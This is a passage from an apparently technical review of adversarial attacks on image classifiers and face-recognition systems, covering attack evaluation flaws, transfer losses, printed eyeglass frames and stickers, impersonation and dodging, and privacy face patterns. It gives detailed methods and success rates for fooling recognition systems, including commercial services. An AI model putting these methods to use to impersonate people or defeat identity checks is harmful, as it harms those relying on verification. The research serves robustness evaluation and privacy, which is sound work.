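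The third problem is that some software returns the last image instead of the best one. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

They then repeated the evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each and corrected the failures they found. The third column gives the share of images on which the original attack was still improving when it stopped.

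| Defence | Accuracy, original attack | Unfinished runs | Accuracy, corrected attack | Main corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | none | 1% | logits in place of probabilities |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 11% | 9% | loss averaged over nearby points, best image kept, more steps |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 90% | 0% | the same three |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 100% | 0% | 100 steps in place of 10 |
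| Detector of adversarial images | 77% | 74% | 1% | 100 steps in place of 50, normalised gradients |
| JPEG compression | 74% | none | 1% | approximate gradient for the compression, attack that aims for high confidence |
| Network with a rejection class | 75% | 100% | 3% | more steps, loss that avoids the rejection class |

Five of the seven original attacks stopped too early, but only the ensemble result isolates the effect of adding steps. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to zero. The other four corrections also changed the gradient or the loss, so they don't show how much the extra steps contributed. More steps would not have fixed the attack on defensive distillation, whose gradients were numerically useless.

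The original attack on the JPEG compression defence shows the disadvantage of stopping at the first success. The defence's developers ran DeepFool, which stops at the class boundary, on the undefended network, and many of the resulting images no longer fooled the network after compression.

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six more recent defences. On each, the attack failed on between two and ten of ten test images even with no bound on the perturbation, and they called the robustness estimates unreliable. A misclassified image certainly exists when there is no bound, so these failures prove that the attack can get stuck, but not that a misclassified image exists within 8 grey levels, the bound at which the accuracies had been measured. Passing the checks doesn't prove robustness either, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge, because the checks detect only known failures.

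### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Pintor and colleagues computed the loss at 2,000 points in every iteration to average out the noise of k-winners-take-all. One such iteration takes about as much computation as 2,000 ordinary ones, so a fair comparison has to count passes through the network. *AttackBench* limits attacks to 2,000 passes, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary iterations of one forward and one backward pass each.

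The benchmark covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, tested on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. All of them are dodging attacks, though some aim at several classes in turn. It ranks them by *optimality*, which measures how quickly accuracy falls as the bound grows:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{A_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Each A is the area under a curve of accuracy plotted against the bound, up to the bound at which the best known perturbations reduce accuracy to zero. $A_0$ is the area if no attack succeeded, $A_{\text{attack}}$ is the area for the attack in question, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the area for the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. If a network has an accuracy of 90% without an attack and the curve ends at a bound of 10 grey levels, $A_0$ is 9. If $A_{\text{best}}$ is 3 and $A_{\text{attack}}$ is 4, the optimality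 is 5/6, or 83%.

More passes did not always help. Under the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, the DDN attack, which adjusts the length of the perturbation separately from its direction, scored 92.9% with about 2,000 passes. APGD achieved the same score with about 1,530, and targeted APGD scored 92.2% with about 1,000. But targeted APGD took more than twice as long as DDN, so the number of passes is only a rough measure of running time.

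When the number of passes is limited, restarts leave fewer for the rest of the attack. One library's version of APGD uses five random starts by default, while the original uses one. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, the library's version scored about 26% and the original scored 90.9%. *AttackBench* attributes the difference to the restarts, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller bounds.

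The loss may matter more than the number of steps. On ImageNet under the L-infinity norm, the original APGD code scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, while another library's version, which uses DLR by default, scored 97%. The two programs also differ in other ways, so the loss may not explain the whole gap. None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size, and nearly all of the high-ranking ones normalised or projected the gradient.

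The score is relative to the best attack tested, so a weakness that all the attacks share would not lower it. In 2026, 100 iterations per gradient run was still usual for routine evaluations, since RobustBench still used AutoAttack.

### Dodging transfers after a single step

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues compared how well impersonation and dodging attacks transfer between ImageNet networks. They chose 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly, altered them to fool one network (the surrogate) and tested them on the other four. Their main attack used the optimiser Adam for 100 iterations, by which time the loss had converged. They allowed large perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 grey levels. Perturbations below 2 levels fooled the surrogate but did not transfer well.

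When the goal was dodging, the other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the images, depending on the pair. With a single gradient step of about the same size, they misclassified between 75% and 93%. The extra 99 steps did not clearly improve transfer, although they did fool the surrogate on the few images where the single step had failed.

When the goal was impersonation, the other networks almost never assigned the images to the target class. Liu and colleagues had picked targets very different in meaning from the true class, which probably made the task harder. But *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) also reports that strong targeted transfer is hard to find, with an average expected rate of 0.02.

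Liu and colleagues found that the networks' class boundaries were well aligned, so an image that one network misclassifies is likely to be misclassified by another. But the networks' gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so a perturbation that raises the target's logit on one network may not raise it much on another.

Liu and colleagues improved impersonation by optimizing each image against several networks at once. A large proportion of the images were then also classified as the target class by a network outside the group. Some also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data the researchers did not know.

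### Impersonation improves for hundreds of steps

Later studies of targeted transfer, like studies of dodging, typically stopped after 20 iterations or fewer. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was too early. They attacked 1,000 images with ImageNet labels, using the target classes that came with the dataset, a bound of 16 grey levels and a step size of 2. At that step size a pixel can cross its whole allowed range in 16 steps, so 20 iterations are enough to use the full bound, and any further improvement has to come from rearranging the perturbation.

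Their attacks used three existing techniques to make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate: adding momentum from earlier gradients, smoothing each gradient over neighbouring pixels, and randomly resizing and padding the image before computing the gradient. Random resizing and padding had a substantial effect by itself, but each of the other two made little difference alone.

Zhao and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the *logit loss*, which is simply the target's logit with a minus sign:

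$$L = -z_t$$

The table gives the share of images that the second network assigned to the target class.

| Surrogate and second network | Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50, VGG-16 | cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
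| ResNet-50, VGG-16 | logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, Inception v3 | cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50, Inception v3 | logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 | cross-entropy | 13.1% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 | logit | 17.2% | 39.7% | 43.7% |
| VGG-16, ResNet-50 | cross-entropy | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| VGG-16, ResNet-50 | logit | 3.3% | 8.7% | 11.2% |

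In the first pair, changing only the loss and staying at 20 iterations adds 2.4 percentage points, keeping cross-entropy but running it for 300 iterations adds 15.7, and making both changes adds 45.6. The choice of loss therefore makes little difference at 20 iterations and a large one at 300.

Stopping early can reverse which loss looks better. Zhao and colleagues also tested Po+Trip, an earlier loss that makes the gradient grow as the attack proceeds. On groups of surrogates similar to the attacked network, Po+Trip averaged 56.8% after 20 iterations and cross-entropy 51.6%. After 100 iterations, cross-entropy led with 87.7% to Po+Trip's 84.4%.

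They chose 300 iterations to ensure convergence, but the logit loss may not have converged by then. In the first pair, its success rate rose by another 9.2 points between 100 and 300 iterations. Running 300 iterations took about three seconds per image, so computing time was not an obstacle.

Some targets were much harder than others. With the logit loss, the success rate fell from 83.8% for the class that ranked second on the original image to 52.8% for the class that ranked last. With cross-entropy, it fell from 89.9% to 25.1%. Cross-entropy was better for the easiest target, where impersonation is close to dodging, and much worse for the hardest.

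In a test on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial recognition service, the choice of loss also affected impersonation but not dodging. Zhao and colleagues computed 100 attack images using four networks together. The service returned the target label for 18 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy. The true label disappeared from its answer for 51 images with either loss. The impersonation counts are generous because the target only had to appear among as many as ten returned labels, and similar labels counted as the same.

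### Why cross-entropy stops improving

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gradient. As derived earlier, the cross-entropy gradient for impersonation shrinks toward zero as the target's probability approaches 1, while the gradient of the logit loss with respect to the target's logit always has size 1.

This explanation is incomplete, because their attack discards the size of the gradient. It divides each gradient by its length before adding it to the momentum, then uses only the sign of the result. Unless rounding destroys the gradient, the two losses must differ mainly in the direction of their gradients.

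Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, recorded the logits of 50 images during attacks on ResNet-50 to examine the gap between the target's logit and the others. With cross-entropy, the gap grew rapidly in the first few iterations, then levelled off at around 10. After that, the target's logit and the others fell together. With the logit loss, the gap kept growing, although the logits of some other classes also rose. Weng and colleagues argue that a larger gap makes an image more likely to cross the class boundaries of an unknown network too.

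To keep the gap growing, they divided all the logits by a temperature T before computing cross-entropy, as in defensive distillation. If the gap normally stops growing at 10, a temperature of 5 should let it reach about 50.

Suppose the target class has a logit of 12 and two other classes have logits of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the target's probability is 0.99994, the gradient is tiny, and 73% of its weight on the other two classes goes to the class with logit 2. At a temperature of 5, the target's probability is 0.80, the gradient is more than 600 times as large, and that share falls to 55%. The increase in size doesn't affect the sign step, but the change in direction can.

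The table shows the effect of the temperature on impersonation of DenseNet-121 classes. All results are averages of five repetitions.

| Loss | ResNet-50 surrogate, 20 iterations | ResNet-50 surrogate, 300 iterations | VGG-16 surrogate, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 27.0% | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 34.2% | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 33.3% | 77.8% | 7.8% |
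| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 31.6% | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 30.4% | 74.3% | 13.8% |
| Logit loss | 31.4% | 71.8% | 13.9% |

Weng and colleagues' results for ordinary cross-entropy and the logit loss are close to those of Zhao and colleagues, but the two studies disagree about hard targets. For the lowest-ranked class, Weng and colleagues measured 7.0% with cross-entropy, compared with 25.1% in the earlier study. Their figure for the logit loss, 52.4%, hardly differs from the earlier one.

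At very high temperatures, cross-entropy turns into the logit loss. All 1,000 classes then have nearly equal probabilities, so the attack pushes against all of them about equally. If the final layer's weights sum to almost zero across the classes, as Weng and colleagues assume, these pushes cancel and only the pull towards the target remains. A temperature of 100 gave 72.3% with the ResNet-50 surrogate, close to the logit loss.

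It is still unclear how much an attacker should suppress the other classes. Zhao and colleagues consider it unnecessary, because Carlini and Wagner's margin loss transferred much less well than the logit loss in their tests. But the margin loss suppresses only the current runner-up class. A temperature of 5 suppresses more classes and does better than the logit loss on ResNet-50, but worse on VGG-16. A large gap on the surrogate seems to help, but the best way to produce it depends on the network.

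Weng and colleagues also tried minimising the angle between the image's final-layer features and the target class's weights. Combined with a temperature of 5, this raised the success rate to 82.4% for attacks computed on ResNet-50 and transferred to DenseNet-121. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the same combination succeeded on only 2.3% of images.

### What else raises targeted transfer

Before the longer runs, the best results came from attacks that require training additional networks. One of these, TTP, trains an image generator for each target class. With a bound of 16 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zhao and colleagues measured 79.6% success on DenseNet-121 for TTP and 75.9% for 300 iterations with the logit loss. With four ResNets as surrogates, the logit loss reached 99.4% and TTP 92.9%. At a bound of 8, the logit loss did better than TTP with either one surrogate or four.

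Other researchers kept 300 iterations and changed what happens in each one. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) uses both the whole image and a part of it in each iteration, which takes two forward passes. It lists three other methods that need at least five passes per iteration, so runs with the same number of iterations can require very different amounts of computation.

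Another method projects the image onto three-dimensional objects during the attack. Weng and colleagues combined it with a version of cross-entropy that scales the logits by the gap between the two largest. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 300 iterations, the attack succeeded on 93.3% of images against DenseNet-121, but on at most 1.2% against two adversarially trained networks.

An attacker can also fine-tune a finished adversarial image. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) does this and averages the versions produced along the way. For images computed on DenseNet-121 with cross-entropy, this raised targeted success on VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%. For images computed on ResNet-50, success on Inception v3 rose from 3.9% to 13.6%. Weaker starting attacks gained the most. With the logit loss, images computed on ResNet-50 gained about ten percent on DenseNet-121, while their success on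 Inception v3 almost doubled.

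## 2019 to 2026: face recognition by similarity score

A classifier with a fixed list of identities needs retraining whenever a new person joins. Many face-recognition systems avoid this by using the network only to turn each photograph into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the face. To check someone's identity, the system compares the embeddings of a new photograph and a stored one, and accepts the match if they are similar enough. To add a person, the operator only has to store a photograph.

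The usual measure is *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The similarity score is 1 when the embeddings a and b point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The operator chooses a threshold score for accepting a match by testing pairs of photographs of different people. At a *false acceptance rate* of 0.001, for example, the system wrongly accepts one such pair in a thousand as the same person.

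In *verification*, the system compares a photograph with one stored photograph. In *identification*, it compares the photograph with all the stored ones and chooses the most similar. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls a system *closed-set* if everyone it may have to recognise was in the training data, and *open-set* if it also has to handle people it was not trained on.

### Training a generator of eyeglass frames

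In 2019, Sharif and colleagues returned to their eyeglass attack, using it against networks that combined the two designs. They took two existing embedding networks, VGG and OpenFace, and trained a small classifier on top of each to recognise either 10 or 143 people.

The 2016 attack used gradient descent to change the colours of a single pair of eyeglass frames. The later attack used it to train a *generator*, a network that turns 25 random numbers into an image of frames. The gradient still runs back through the face-recognition network to the colours of the frames, but then continues into the generator and changes its weights. After training, the attacker can produce many different frames by drawing new random numbers.

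The generator also made the frames look ordinary. No formula defines that quality, so Sharif and colleagues trained another network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish generated frames from 16,680 images based on real designs. Training rewarded the generator for frames that the discriminator classified as real and for frames that misled the face-recognition network.

For dodging, the attack raises the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities minus the true class's probability. For impersonation, it raises the target's probability minus the sum of all the others. Because probabilities add up to one, these objectives equal $1 - 2p_{\text{true}}$ and $2p_t - 1$. Carlini and Wagner had found losses of this kind unreliable, but Sharif and colleagues reported that the generator trained faster with this loss than with cross-entropy or the logit gap, possibly because they updated it with Adam, which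 largely compensates for the tiny gradients that such losses produce at the start.

On digital images, the generator was no more successful overall than direct descent with 300 iterations. Both methods always succeeded at dodging, and both always succeeded at impersonation on the 10-person networks. On the 143-person VGG network, impersonation succeeded in 88% of attempts with the generator and 98% with direct descent. On the 143-person OpenFace network, the rates were 90% and 88%. Direct descent had an easier task in this test because it ignored whether a printer could reproduce the colours.

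A version of PGD that limited the change to each pixel did much worse. Its success rates were 37% to 85% for dodging but only 3% to 13% for impersonation.

The generator's advantage appeared when three of the researchers wore printed eyeglass frames and moved their heads in front of a camera. Averaged over twelve attempts at each goal, dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames with the generator and 67% with the 2016 method. Impersonation succeeded in 68% with the generator and 31% with the 2016 method. But if an impersonation failed, the researchers chose another target at random, and eight of the twelve attempts needed at least two targets. The impersonation averages cover only the final targets, so the selection of targets partly favored the generator.

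In four of the twelve impersonations, no video frame reached the probability threshold the researchers set for accepting an identification. When they varied the lighting instead of the pose, dodging succeeded in 96% of video frames and impersonation in 61%.

Ordinary-looking eyeglass frames sometimes caused dodging by accident. Before its training data included images with such frames, the 143-person VGG network misidentified the wearer 26.87% of the time when the frames came from a generator not yet trained to attack. It identified the wearer as a randomly chosen target less than 0.01% of the time.

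### The two goals as similarities

Tong and colleagues wrote both goals for both kinds of system, with a limit on the size of the perturbation r in each case:

| System | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of identities | maximise $\ell(S(x + Mr),\, y)$ | minimise $\ell(S(x + Mr),\, y_t)$ |
| Embeddings | maximise $d(S(x + Mr),\, S(x^*))$ | minimise $d(S(x + Mr),\, S(x_t^*))$ |

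S is the network, and M is a mask that restricts the change to an area such as eyeglass frames. In the first row, ℓ is the cross-entropy, y is the attacker's true identity, and $y_t$ is the target's. In the second row, d is one minus the cosine similarity, and $x^*$ and $x_t^*$ are stored photographs of the attacker and the target, respectively. Dodging therefore lowers the similarity to the attacker's photograph, and impersonation raises the similarity to the target's.

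With the new loss, dodging still starts with a weaker gradient than impersonation, but only by a factor of about 2.5, whereas the factor can be a thousand with cross-entropy. If θ is the angle between two embeddings, their similarity is cos θ, which changes at a rate of sin θ as the angle changes. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports an average similarity of 0.92 between two photographs of the same person, where dodging starts, and 0.09 between photographs of two different people, where impersonation starts. The rate is 0.39 at a similarity of 0.92 and almost 1 at 0.09.

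The impersonation gradient also shrinks much less than it does with cross-entropy. At a similarity of 0.5, which would be high for two different people, the rate is still 0.87.

### Success with partial knowledge

Tong and colleagues first attacked five closed-set networks that each recognised the same 100 people, using one test photograph per person. In one attack, PGD changed the whole image by up to 8 grey levels in 40 steps. In others, PGD took 200 steps and changed the colours without limit, but only within the area of digitally simulated eyeglass frames, stickers or a face mask. For impersonation, the target was always the next person on the list.

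The experiments varied whether the attacker knew the network's training data, its architecture, both or neither. An attacker who knew only one or neither had to compute the images on a surrogate. If the architecture was unknown, the surrogate combined the other four architectures. The table gives the range of success rates across the five networks.

| Attack and goal | Neither known | Training data known | Architecture known | Both known |
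|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, dodging | 40–87% | 51–92% | 81–100% | 94–100% |
| Whole image, impersonation | 11–23% | 15–32% | 35–100% | 87–100% |
| Eyeglass frames, dodging | 3–23% | 3–28% | 26–90% | 98–100% |
| Eyeglass frames, impersonation | 0–2% | 0–2% | 3–28% | 58–99% |
| Face mask, dodging | 26–30% | 32–42% | 54–83% | 99–100% |
| Face mask, impersonation | 0–1% | 0–1% | 1–26% | 60–100% |

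An attacker who knew both could reproduce the network, and then impersonation and dodging usually both succeeded. With less knowledge, the success rate fell much more for impersonation than for dodging. The same happens when attacks made on one ImageNet network are used against another.

Tong and colleagues concluded that knowing the architecture helps an attacker far more than knowing the training data. Their experiment may exaggerate the difference, because they built each network from a published embedding network with the same architecture and presumably built the surrogates the same way. If so, an attacker who knew the architecture also started from the same published weights.

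Using an ensemble of surrogates raised the success rate more than adding momentum to the gradient steps. When the attacker knew only the training data, dodging attacks on the whole image fooled the FaceNet network in 42% of cases with a single surrogate. The rate rose to 52% with momentum, 73% with the ensemble and 83% with both.

The researchers then attacked open-set systems whose thresholds were set for a false acceptance rate of 0.001. An attacker with no knowledge of the VGGFace system could dodge it with eyeglass frames in 79% of cases, compared with 23% for the closed-set version. For FaceNet, the rates were 54% and 13%. One reason may be that a dodger only needs a similarity score below the threshold. An accessory also hides part of the face, which may lower the score by itself.

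Tong and colleagues took these results as evidence that open-set systems are more vulnerable. But whole-image dodging succeeded less often on open-set systems, with rates falling from 40% to 26% on VGGFace and from 83% to 55% on FaceNet. The tests also used different photograph collections for the two kinds of system. Impersonation with accessories remained difficult on open-set systems, with success rates mostly below 10% when the attacker did not have the model.

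A dodging perturbation can also work for several people at once. Tong and colleagues computed one perturbation for a group of photographs by repeatedly raising the lowest loss in the group. When 20 people shared one face-mask pattern, dodging succeeded in 56% to 91% of cases on the closed-set networks, compared with 3% to 21% for a shared whole-image perturbation. They described effective impersonation with a shared perturbation as an open problem.

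### Printed stickers and the choice of threshold

Zheng and colleagues noted that the eyeglass studies had attacked networks trained to recognise at most 143 people. Modern embedding networks such as ArcFace are trained on the faces of tens of thousands of people. The researchers tested printed forehead stickers on ArcFace with ten volunteers, who faced the camera with a neutral expression under normal lighting.

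The dodging stickers lowered the average similarity to the wearer's own photograph from 0.92 to 0.31. The impersonation stickers raised the average similarity to the target's photograph from 0.09 to 0.30. Zheng and colleagues reported similarities because success rates depend on the threshold.

Whether dodging is easier than impersonation depends partly on how strict a threshold the operator sets. Judged by each volunteer's average similarity score, one of the ten dodging attacks and seven of the ten impersonations would succeed at a threshold of 0.23. At 0.30, five of each would succeed. At 0.40, nine dodging attacks and two impersonations would succeed.

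To make the stickers work under different conditions, Zheng and colleagues minimised the average loss over many simulated poses, positions and lighting conditions. They expected the non-convex problem to be easier if descent began with the easy conditions and added the hard ones gradually. For each condition i, they therefore weighted the loss $L_i$ by

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{L_i}{\lambda}$$

and raised λ during the run. For dodging, the loss is (1 + cos θ)/2, so a similarity of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.4 gives 0.7. With λ at 0.8, the weights are 0.25 and 0.125, and the easier condition counts twice as much. With λ at 2, they are 0.70 and 0.65, so the two conditions count almost equally.

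In a dodging example with one volunteer, this method lowered the loss more slowly than equal weights at first, but ended at a lower value. Its stickers also did better than those from an earlier method, AdvHat, which left average similarities of 0.38 for dodging and 0.24 for impersonation. The weights may not account for all of that improvement, because the new method also corrected for how printers and cameras change colours.

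The impersonation stickers transferred only partly to other networks. They raised the similarity to the target by 0.21 on ArcFace, the network Zheng and colleagues had computed them for, but by only 0.08 to 0.12 on three others.

### One image that matches two people

A classifier with a fixed list of people gives only one answer, so an attacker who successfully impersonates someone else also avoids being recognized. A verification system compares each pair of photographs separately, so one image can match both the attacker and the person being impersonated.

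Suppose the attacker's stored photograph has the embedding (1, 0), the target's has (0, 1), and the threshold is 0.4. An altered image with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 to the attacker's photograph and 0.6 to the target's, so the system would accept it as either person. An identification system that returned only the most similar photograph would name the attacker, if the attacker was in the database.

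If the attacker's and target's embeddings are 90 degrees apart and the attack moves the image's embedding straight from the first towards the second, the image starts to match the target after about 24 degrees. It still matches the attacker until about 66 degrees, so an attack that stops soon after impersonation succeeds leaves the attacker recognisable.

Real embeddings have far more than two dimensions, so the attack can also move an image's embedding in a direction unrelated to either person. In three dimensions, for example, an image at (0.3, 0.5, 0.81) matches only the target, and one at (0.3, 0.1, 0.95) matches neither person.

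Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, tested how often images made for impersonation also dodge. They ran seven existing attacks on three embedding networks (IR152, FaceNet and MobileFace), using two face datasets and a bound of 10 grey levels. On the network used to compute the images, 48.5% to 99.8% of them no longer matched the attacker. On the other two networks, the share was 0% to 18.2%.

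These percentages include images that failed at impersonation, so they do not directly give the share of successful impersonations that also dodged. One attack computed on MobileFace succeeded at impersonation on the other networks in 25.6% of cases on average. It dodged IR152 in 2.2% of cases and FaceNet in 18.2%, an average of 10.2%. Even if every image that dodged was also a successful impersonation, at least 60% of the successful impersonations still matched the attacker.

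Zhou and colleagues attribute this to where the boundaries lie. An attacker who has the model can keep changing the image until it has crossed both the boundary into the target's region and the boundary out of the attacker's own. Another network's boundaries lie elsewhere, so the same image may only just enter the target's region and still be inside the attacker's.

### Seeking both goals at once

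An obvious remedy is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{imp}} + L_{\text{dodge}}$$

Zhou and colleagues computed each loss from the squared distance between embeddings scaled to length one, which equals 2 − 2 cos θ. $L_{\text{imp}}$ is the squared distance to the target's photograph, and $L_{\text{dodge}}$ is minus the squared distance to the attacker's original image. The attack starts from that original image, where the gradient of the dodging loss is zero, so the first step follows only the impersonation loss.

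After that the two losses compete, and a perturbation that improves dodging can undo part of the impersonation. To reduce this conflict, Zhou and colleagues divided the attack into three stages:

- *Priming* minimises the weighted sum over the whole image.
- *Pruning* sets the smallest changes back to zero, on the assumption that they matter least.
- *Restoration* fills only those places with new changes, using a smaller λ to favour dodging.

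The table shows how each stage affected images computed on MobileFace, when pruning removed 20% of the changes. The last column is the average for the other networks.

| Version | Dodging, IR152 | Dodging, FaceNet | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation loss only | 2.2% | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| After priming | 3.9% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| After pruning | 3.4% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| After restoration | 5.4% | 32.5% | 26.3% |

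Removing a random 20% of the changes instead of the smallest ones cut impersonation to 15.1% and dodging on FaceNet to 4.4%, which supports removing the smallest.

The evidence that pruning is better than continuing the descent is weaker. Zhou and colleagues say that continuing with a smaller λ improves dodging but worsens impersonation. But in their reported comparison, they raised λ from 6 to 12, which favours impersonation, and the dodging rate on FaceNet stayed at 26.3%.

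Across all seven attacks, the three-stage method raised dodging rates on networks other than the surrogate to between 0.2% and 37.5%. Average impersonation rates also rose slightly. An attacker without access to the target model would still usually fail to achieve both dodging and impersonation.

### When the face detector is unknown

An attack can fail even when the attacker knows the embedding network, because a recognition system first finds, crops and resizes the face. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the exact ArcFace network but varied these steps. They tested only dodging, on 3,000 photographs of 300 people.

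Two of their three attacks, LowKey and TIP-IM, are privacy tools that alter a photograph so that recognition systems cannot link it to other photographs of the same person. LowKey moves the photograph's embedding away from the original's while limiting visible changes. TIP-IM also pulls the embedding towards other people's faces, so it combines dodging with a form of impersonation, as Zhou and colleagues did.

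The third attack uses momentum. Croft and colleagues adapted it from *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark for the robustness of face recognition. They say the benchmark showed that the attack often succeeds against verification systems, with or without access to the model.

When the attack and the system used the same face detector, dodging succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases. With different detectors, the rate sometimes fell sharply. LowKey images computed with the Centerface detector succeeded in only 22% of cases against a system that used OpenCV's detector. The two detectors cropped the images differently, and the parts of the face that most influenced the network also differed.

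Different crops may not explain the whole drop, because Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector. LowKey images computed with the MTCNN detector had an average similarity of 0.33 to the person's other photographs on a system using the Dlib detector, and 0.18 on one using OpenCV. Yet dodging succeeded 96% of the time with Dlib and only 66% with OpenCV. The OpenCV system probably had a much lower threshold, which makes dodging harder.

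All the thresholds allowed a false acceptance rate of 5%, fifty times the rate used by Tong and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. A stricter system would have a higher threshold, so it would be easier to dodge.

The resizing method made little difference except when the momentum attack used nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of averaging them. In that case, the altered images kept a similarity of 0.87 to 0.99 to the originals.

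The perturbation can also affect face detection. In the main tests, Croft and colleagues kept the crop from the original photograph. When they ran the same detector on the altered image, it placed the face slightly differently, and LowKey's average similarity to the original rose from −0.58 to −0.30.

Averaging the loss over nine variants of cropping and resizing at each step was meant to make the attacks less dependent on one face detector. For attacks computed with MTCNN and tested with OpenCV, it raised LowKey's success from 66% to 90%, the momentum attack's from 69% to 89% and TIP-IM's from 84% to 90%.

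### Privacy patterns on the face

Digital privacy tools cannot help people whom strangers photograph in public. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) therefore designed patterns of stripes or chevrons for people to paint on their faces. They wanted a single pattern that would work for everyone and against unknown models.

They used gradient descent on the width, angle and colours of the pattern, rather than on every pixel, to lower the similarity between photographs of the same person. They ran the descent from ten random starting points for each of four networks, with at most 500 iterations per run, and tested the best pattern from each network on all four. The table gives recognition accuracy for chevrons of any colour on digital images, so a lower number means more successful dodging. Two of the networks share the IResNet50 architecture, but one was trained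 on real faces and the other on synthetic ones.

| Pattern computed on | IResNet50, synthetic faces | FaceNet | IResNet50, real faces | TransFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet50, synthetic faces | 50.7% | 9.0% | 82.8% | 85.3% |
| FaceNet | 55.5% | 0.6% | 57.9% | 36.4% |
| IResNet50, real faces | 68.3% | 15.2% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| TransFace | 42.3% | 2.3% | 53.0% | 46.6% |

Of the four networks, only FaceNet was most vulnerable to the pattern computed on it. For each of the other three, a pattern computed on a different network worked better than the best pattern from ten runs on the network itself. Gradient descent on those three therefore missed better patterns, even though it had only a few numbers to adjust and ten starting points.

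When Borsukiewicz and colleagues restricted the colours to a fixed set, the most effective chevrons still reduced FaceNet's accuracy to 3.7%, but the other three networks remained at least 70% accurate.

Three patterns were also tested on 20 people, in 1,120 photographs. The simulations overestimated how well the patterns would work but mostly ranked the patterns and the networks in the right order.
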